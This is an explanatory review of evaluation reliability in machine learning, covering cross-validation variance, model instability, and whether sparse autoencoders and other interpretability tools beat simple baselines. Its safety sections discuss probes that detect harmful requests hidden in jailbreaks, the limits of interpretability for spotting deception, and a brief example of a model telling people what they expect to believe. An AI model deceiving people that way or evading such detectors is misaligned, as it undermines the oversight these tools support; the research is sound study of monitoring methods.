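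The effect can be large. In simulated datasets with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, Bates and colleagues found that the usual intervals from cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time, when they should have missed it 10% of the time. These intervals rely on an estimate of the variance of the cross-validation result, and Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no such estimate is unbiased for all kinds of data.

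Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived an approximate correction. Suppose a team has results from J splits, each result has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / J)

The variance the team observes among its J results, S², is on average only σ² × (1 − ρ), because it leaves out the shared error. Writing the first formula in terms of S² gives

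variance of the average = S² × (1/J + ρ / (1 − ρ))

The usual calculation has only the 1/J. Since ρ is unknown, Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the test set's share of the data, n_test / (n_test + n_train). The standard error then becomes

S × √(1/J + n_test / n_train)

With ten folds, n_test / n_train is 1/9, so the number under the square root rises from 0.100 to 0.211, which increases the standard error by about 45%.

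In the five-split example, regression's leads have a standard deviation of 0.02. The usual standard error is 0.0089, so the average lead is 2.24 standard errors, just above the 2.13 needed for 95% one-sided confidence with five results. With the corrected standard error of 0.016, the lead is only 1.26 standard errors. More splits would not help much, because they shrink only the 1/J term. Even a thousand splits of these patients would leave a standard error of about 0.013.

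The correction is a rule of thumb. It assumes that a model's result on a test case depends on how many cases the model was trained on, but not on which ones. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for repeated random splits, whose test sets overlap, so applying it to the separate folds of cross-validation goes beyond their derivation. It is still much better than no correction. In simulations on a letter-recognition task, the uncorrected test found nonexistent differences far too often, while the corrected test was usually about right or slightly cautious.

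### Which source matters most?

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured each source of variation separately, using neural networks that are small by today's standards on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. The researchers varied most sources 200 times each, keeping everything else fixed.

Drawing different data changed the scores most. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the tuning produced about the same amount as changing the weights. The seed still matters, because a source with half the variance has 71% of the standard deviation. The overall variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

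These proportions differ between models, and a team can easily mistake seed variance for split variance. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) studied software that checks people's identity by their typing rhythm, and retrained two models three times on each of five folds. Training randomness alone explained 58% of the variation between folds for one model and 19% for the other. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but the two models clearly differed.

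### One patient, many models

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same AUC and still give the same patient very different predicted risks. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) showed this by simulating 1,000 datasets of 100 people and building a penalised regression on each. The average predicted risk was fairly stable, falling between 42% and 58% in 95% of the models. But one person with a true risk of about 50% received predictions ranging from 14% to 85%.

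Researchers with only one dataset can check for this by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample of the same size from their patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeat the whole model-building process, including any tuning, on the new sample and use the new model to predict every original patient's risk. Riley and Collins recommend doing this at least 200 times and comparing the predictions with those of the original model.

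They tried it on 752 heart-attack patients, 53 of whom died within 30 days. The table shows how much the predicted risks changed on average.

| Model | Average change in a patient's predicted risk |
|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 1.9 percentage points |
| Random forest, default settings | 4.7 points |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 1.9 points |
| Random forest, shallow trees, with 300 patients held back to recalibrate it | 4.5 points |

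When the original default forest predicted a 10% risk for a patient, the other versions could predict anything from 0% to 50%. Making the trees shallower removed most of this instability, so forests are not necessarily less stable than regression. The last row shows a drawback of splitting a small dataset, since the forest had only 452 patients left to learn from. Automatic tuning also made the predictions less stable than either fixed choice of settings, probably because 53 deaths are too few to identify the best settings reliably.

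Hu and colleagues argue that comparisons of machine learning and regression should cover stability as well as performance. That seems right, but stability is no substitute for accuracy, since a model that gave everyone the average risk would be very stable but useless. Some instability is also harmless. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a 95% range of 10% to 30% across the bootstrap models. That whole range is above the 8% threshold for "high risk", so the child's classification would hardly ever change.

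### Repeated answers from language models

A language model's score can change even if nobody retrains it. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, repeatedly gave small models the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Over ten runs, a model called R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. (The text of the paper mentions standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but none in its table of re-tested models is above 9.)

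Other teams had trained this model further by rewarding correct answers, and reported better scores. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10% to 15%. In the re-test, the best of their three models scored 2.6 points higher than the original, with a standard error of about 2.9, so it may not have improved at all. DeepScaleR, another of these further-trained models, scored 8.3 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.6. It also scored 8 points higher on the 2025 competition, so it probably did improve. These standard errors reflect only the sampling of answers, not the error from having just 30 problems.

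Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also found that the same model's score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even when they averaged over several seeds. A team that copies a baseline's score from another paper may therefore be measuring a difference in hardware.

### Do safety methods find the same thing twice?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find interpretable features inside a model, such as one that is active in text about percentages. Some hope to check a model's safety by listing all its features, which would be easier if there were one correct list.

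In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on identical data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. An SAE has two sets of weights for each feature, one that detects it and one that writes it back into the activations. For each set of weights, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both sets gave it the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

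Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features by this measure, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so failing to find a feature for deception in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none. SAEs with an older design (ReLU) were more consistent than those with a newer one (TopK).

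Later research suggests a milder reading. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little information and lie in groups of directions that do recur. Different SAEs may be describing the same part of the activations along different axes. That would make claims about that part as a whole more reliable, but not claims about a single feature.

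Ghosh and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The SAEs needed far more data to learn the same features as the full-data version than to reconstruct activations almost as well, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features are reproducible.

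*Circuits* have a similar problem. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal connections that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in bootstrap samples of the same prompts. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. With fresh prompts from the same sources, the overlap was 0.79, so bootstrapping may exaggerate how much circuits differ between real datasets.

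Changing the search method mattered more. In one model, two versions of the method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so a researcher could present either as the explanation of the behaviour with equally good scores. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

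The evidence on steering is more reassuring in some respects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors made with seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but tended to work well or badly on the same datasets. Vectors from all seven types had very uneven effects, so better prompts would probably not have made steering reliable. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), which breaks steering vectors into separate concepts, repeated its analysis with another seed and found broadly similar concepts, although their number and level of detail changed.

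*PrivMark* (2026) gives an example of a stable result. Its method alters images slightly to stop AI models from revealing private information about them. The researchers retrained the part of the system that generates the alterations with seven seeds and repeated the full evaluation each time. No standard deviation exceeded 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the ranking of methods never changed. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the seed, but weaker evidence that it does not depend on the choice of data, because the images used to set up the method stayed the same.

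### Which repetitions are worth the cost?

The easiest repetitions involve no training. Resampling the test cases takes almost no compute, and generating several answers to each question is usually feasible. Probes and simple steering vectors also take little compute to rebuild, because the language model stays fixed, so there is little reason to test them on only one split.

When training takes a lot of computing time, repeated tuning is usually the first thing researchers drop. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 training runs took 1,070 hours when each was tuned separately and 21 hours when all of them shared one tuning run. Runs that share tuning have the same hyperparameters, so they also share some of their error, as overlapping folds do. When only the starting weights changed, 100 of these runs gave at most as much information as about two separately tuned runs. That rose to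 between two and ten when only the data split changed, and to between two and 100 when everything except the tuning changed. Changing more things at once took no extra computing time.

A team that has enough compute for three training runs should therefore use a new split and a new seed in each, and train the baseline on the same three splits. Three runs are too few to measure the variance well, but they may show that a lead disappears when the split and seed change. A team that can do only one run can still compare the two finished models on enough test cases, with repeated answers to each. That may be enough for a company to choose between the two models, but it doesn't show that the new training method would beat the baseline again if both were retrained.

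Repeating the experiment on smaller models is a possible substitute, but it may understate how much results vary in larger ones. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more in larger models. Paulo and Belrose found the least overlap between SAEs trained on the largest model they tested, although those SAEs also had more features, which by itself reduces overlap.

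## Do sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines?

Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds different features with every seed, it could still be useful if detectors built on those features worked better than simpler ones. The claim that they do is the closest match in AI safety to the medical dispute, because one of the simpler detectors is a logistic regression, and researchers have compared it with SAE-based detectors on more than 100 datasets. SAEs have mostly done no better than simple methods, and often worse, at detecting or producing concepts that somebody had already named. The best remaining case for them is that they may find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

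### How an SAE works

At each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B). Each number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time doesn't help much. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and that a model can hold more concepts than there are numbers in the list by letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once.

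An SAE is a small network that tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder uses those values to rebuild x as closely as it can:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function f sets most feature values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the original design, training minimises

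‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes the SAE for using many features at once.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the SAE had three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the latter. A real SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active at each token.

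An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers label them afterwards. They usually show another language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. They then score the label by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

SAEs appeal to safety researchers because they need no labelled examples, so they might reveal a dangerous tendency that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers also hoped that a detector using a few readable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They can also turn a feature up or down to steer the model. When Anthropic turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, its chatbot kept bringing up the bridge.

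Early results were encouraging. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that SAE features were easier to interpret than those from the baseline methods, especially in a model's early layers, though a feature can be easy to interpret without being useful.

### Two logistic regressions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of detector on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They gave the texts to Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. The simplest baseline was a logistic regression on the activation itself.

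The SAE probe was also a logistic regression, but its inputs were the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. In the 2019 medical review, giving the two models different predictors was a fault. Here the experiment is meant to test that difference, and the test is fair because the SAE computes its features from the same activation. The features therefore contain no information that the activation lacks, so an SAE can help only by making the useful information easier to find. This should matter most when the training data are poor.

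The other four baselines were a regression on a few combinations of activations that capture most of their variation, a method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, boosted trees, and a small neural network. The researchers used validation data to choose among ten hyperparameter settings for each method.

They then asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the five baselines. For each task, they chose the best method by validation AUC alone and recorded its AUC on the test set. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added.

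With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options. This can happen because validation scores are partly luck, so a lucky SAE probe sometimes gets chosen over a better baseline.

The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, and tried four.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
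|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples, up to 1,024 | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

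In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

An SAE feature can fail in ways that its readable label doesn't indicate. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words but not at all to the French ones.

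The comparison was not perfectly even. Kantamneni and colleagues used five kinds of classifier on the raw activations but only logistic regression on the SAE features, and they worked at the layer where the baselines did best. Both choices could have hurt the SAEs. But they also narrowed down the SAE settings using average scores on the test sets, a mild form of leakage that favours the SAEs. They repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company. None of these imbalances is large enough to hide a substantial general advantage for SAEs, but they could hide a small one on some kinds of task.

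### Advantages that disappeared

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Their probes used the whole prompt instead of only its last token, by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. For the baseline, they took the highest value of each number in the raw activations in the same way. This makes a weak baseline, because the individual numbers in an activation have no particular meaning, so their highest values don't either.

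Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on some of their own datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and those that used the whole prompt did so on 19.6%. But the baselines still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, with the score

score = Σ w_t (x_t · v), where w_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ exp(x_s · q)

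Here x_t is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all tokens in the prompt. Training sets two lists of numbers, q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines how strongly each token counts for or against the concept. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

These figures come from few datasets. The paper mentions 60, but the three percentages are consistent only with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Still, more than half of the apparent wins depended on giving the baseline less of the prompt.

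Something similar happened when the researchers used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences. It disagreed with many of the labels in a widely used grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Another feature showed that in a second dataset, text written by AI usually ended with a full stop, while human text often ended with a space. The researchers later found that they could have discovered both problems with an ordinary logistic regression. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single SAE feature was right considerably more often than the regression, probably because it had less freedom to learn the wrong labels.

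In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly "tricked" them until they looked hard for a strong baseline. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their conclusion against SAEs more credible.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, published similar results on a safety task in 2025. They used probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on prompts from new sources and on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

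An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit its training examples well. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would carry over to new situations better than one free to use everything.

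Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the original probe.

This result has two limitations. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for any method to do better, so the task could show that SAEs were unnecessary but not that they were helpful. The team had also already used SAE features to clean the data. Through one feature that responded to question marks, they found that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe as well, so some of the baseline's success may be due to the SAE.

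Marks, another interpretability researcher, raised the deeper objection that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. The DeepMind team had itself suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help a probe that uses only a few features. But a member of the team replied to Marks that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, because people need to detect harmful intent, and the SAE had failed to isolate it while a linear probe had found it easily.

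I think the result is good evidence against using SAEs for this job, though it does little to settle whether their features are real. The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results as well as its own, but expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

### The AxBench scores

Steering needs a separate test, because a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from the published labels of SAE features. A language model wrote 72 texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed labelled data learned from these and 72 ordinary texts. The researchers then scored how well each method detected the concept in new texts and how well it steered Gemma 2 to include the concept in answers to unrelated requests.

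| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
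| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) that take little compute. Difference in means is the simple steering vector described earlier.

Prompting beat SAE steering on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. Difference in means had a much smaller lead over SAEs, winning on 58.7%.

The detection scores suggest that many SAE labels were wrong or too vague. When the researchers used the labelled texts to choose the feature, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to the other methods' scores, but also to that of a logistic regression on word counts. A language model had written the texts, and its choice of words may have revealed the concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results.

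Wu and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because they introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, in the same paper as the benchmark. ReFT-r1's lead over SAEs therefore deserves some caution, especially because they trained it on labelled texts much like those in the test. But it lost to prompting by a wide margin, so their stake can't explain why prompting came first.

### A rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced the published labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B was active in each post and looked for a matching tag for each feature. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, along with rare tags, then kept the 50 best matches and set the steering strength separately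 for each feature.

On several of the 11 sites, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better. (The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is a stronger claim than its abstract makes.)

An example shows what a good score can mean. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with its "alcohol" feature turned up gave the right answer and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for following the request and 1 for fluency, which the benchmark combines as

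3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

This is a high score on AxBench, but the steering added an irrelevant warning to a correct answer. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt it is useful in finished products.

Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features in the first test, but according to the AxBench paper, the strength was chosen separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data for this choice, with 20 requests and repeated cross-validation instead of five requests for choosing and five for scoring. That probably isn't the main reason for their better scores, because they also tested 100 random features with the features' published labels and got results much like those in AxBench.

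The labels and the choice of features are a better explanation. Features that passed the new selection steered better than random ones, even with their old labels. So AxBench was a reasonable test of the SAEs and labels people could download at the time, but it underestimated what the best features could do.

The rebuttal also favored SAEs in other ways. It kept only the 50 best matches, so it tested concepts that the SAE happened to represent well, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept, such as flattery, and needs a feature for it. The new concepts were also easier. Prompting scores rose too, possibly because tags like "baseball" are simpler than the old labels. LoRA's scores might have risen as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen copied them from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Many of the cancer papers described earlier made the same mistake by comparing scores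 from different patients.

Some of their precautions were good. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven sites, and it also worked on another layer and four other sites, though not well on Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that SAE features can't steer, but showing that they match fine-tuning requires testing both methods on the same concepts.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, also reports favourable results. Steering with one SAE feature beat difference in means on mathematics problems. Xie says it also matched difference in means on following instructions, but those results are mixed. The best SAE feature succeeded 92% of the time at writing in lower case, compared with 96% for difference in means, and 44% of the time at producing JSON, a standard data format, compared with 98%. Xie tuned the steering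 strength separately for each method and ran each experiment once, so small differences mean little, but the JSON gap is large.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features that they defined themselves. Some features tended to occur together, and others could occur only alongside a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They made every feature a direction, so the assumption behind SAEs was true by design.

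The researchers scored each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it most resembled, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The best type of SAE scored about 0.88, while logistic regressions averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The regressions' higher scores aren't surprising, because they had labelled examples of each feature and the SAEs had none. The researchers also deliberately gave the SAEs room for only a quarter of the true features, because real models probably contain more concepts than any SAE can represent. The more useful finding is that SAEs made many errors even on data that suited them, so their failures on real models don't necessarily mean that those models store concepts in a way that doesn't suit SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the artificial data may still leave out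 important properties of real activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger failure when they tested SAEs on activations generated from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as good reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were the most common ones. This is worrying for safety because the features that matter may be rare.

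The same researchers then tested SAEs on real activations against versions whose training was restricted. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value. These baselines did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on standard measures.

| Measure | Partly random baseline | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
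| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A direction that must stay "close to where it began" can still learn more than it might seem. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with some direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. The version with this rule was the one that matched an ordinary SAE on interpretability, so the table is weaker evidence that SAE features are arbitrary than the word "random" implies. It does show that high scores on these measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the right features.

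In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This seems to be because even a random network responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is very easy to describe.

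The features themselves differ, however. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs from trained and random networks and found very little similarity in how their features relate to each other. It also notes that features from random networks tend to respond to single tokens, while those from the later layers of trained models can be more abstract. So SAEs do pick up something a model has learned, but an average interpretability score measures it poorly. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline.

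### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept most of these negative results but argue that the results concern the wrong task. Tests of detection and steering use a concept chosen in advance. For a known concept, researchers can usually collect examples and train a probe, or simply mention the concept in a prompt. An SAE should be more useful for discovering which concepts matter.

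Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than alternatives such as prompting a language model directly or counting words and phrases. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The comparison included real baselines, but the method's inventors ran it, and Movva also co-wrote the paper that now cites it in defence of SAEs.

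A second example comes from research at Anthropic on how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers changed the model's activations to confirm that it was planning the rhyme. The discovery is convincing, but Peng and colleagues cite no attempt to make it by another method.

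Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. If an SAE feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and compare their clicks, without using the SAE again. A misleading feature then wastes some time, whereas in a deception detector it could let deception through.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results that Peng and colleagues discuss, but they drew it after seeing those results. Other researchers doubt that it is a complete defense of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find faults in datasets, then found that logistic regression could reveal them too, although a regression gives only one direction for each task and an SAE gives many separate clues. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks mentioned that searching the training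 data by meaning was a good baseline in an auditing exercise. A member of the DeepMind team said it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't use the model's internals.

Marks also thought that discovering unexpected problems might account for only about 35% of the value of interpretability, and that more would come from known problems for which nobody can collect clean examples. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what it expects them to believe, and its answer would be the same either way whenever the people are right. Logistic regression needs labelled examples that separate the two, so it may not be available as a baseline in the cases that worry safety researchers most. Marks and colleagues had tried an SAE on a simpler problem of this kind, removing a classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels. The SAE worked,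 but deleting the gendered words also worked.

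## Do other safety methods beat simple baselines?

Researchers have re-tested at least five other kinds of safety claim against simple baselines. The baselines usually did much better than the original claims would suggest, and sometimes beat the newer methods, but a few of the newer methods still outperformed them.

### Hallucination detectors and answer length

A *hallucination* is a fluent but false answer from a language model. Detectors try to identify hallucinations without access to the right answer. Semantic entropy, a well-known detector, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary, because guessed answers tend to contradict each other. EigenScore measures the same kind of disagreement in the model's activations, and perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model.

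*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these detectors with a simple baseline, the length of the answer. Two small models answered 11,602 questions from three collections, and another language model judged which answers were false. False answers tended to be longer. The table gives each detector's AUC, averaged over the three collections.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
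| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The paper's introduction describes length as rivalling or exceeding detectors "like Semantic Entropy", but semantic entropy beat all three length measures on average for both models. The best length measure also differed between the models, and picking it after seeing the results makes the baseline look better than it is, just as it can for a new method. Average length, used for both models, had a mean AUC of 0.717. EigenScore barely improved on that, at 0.721, while semantic entropy reached 0.753. The researchers ran the experiment only once, on two small models.

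They also found a fault in how earlier studies had labeled answers as false. Many used ROUGE, a score based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed this test, even if correct, so any detector that responded to length would score well. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other. On one collection, its AUC for Mistral fell from 0.873 to 0.669 when the language model replaced ROUGE as the judge. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

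The abstract gives the largest fall in any detector's score as 45.9%. This was perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584, which the researchers divided by the new score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%. That is still large, and three human raters agreed far more often with the language model than with ROUGE.

### Finding the truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so it is hard to train one to detect whether a model believes a statement that people can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way round this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). The researchers turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe to minimise

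(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two texts being true. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either of them is 0. Training therefore favours a probe that confidently calls one text true and the other false.

In March 2023, Fabien Roger tested a baseline that the original CCS paper had left out, an untrained probe with random weights. Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that such probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Their accuracy is this high partly because CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups of statements is the true one, so researchers reverse any probe that scores below 50%.

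Collin Burns, who led the original research, replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well with most models and datasets. This is a fair defence of CCS, but its improvement over random probes is 20 points, compared with 45 points over coin-tossing.

The original paper's appendix contains a stronger baseline. For each question, it takes the difference between the activations for the two texts. It finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component, and classifies each question by whether its difference is above or below zero along that direction. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by Emmons that this baseline was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, and the paper's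 own experiments largely agreed. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the texts, with little added by the CCS formula.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot distinguish truth from arbitrary yes-or-no properties of a question. For example, a probe can give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question ends in "banana", and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, even though the probe has learned nothing about truth.

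This also happened in practice. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews reduced the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random seed, identified the added word perfectly. The principal-component method failed in the same way, so it is a good baseline but doesn't solve the problem.

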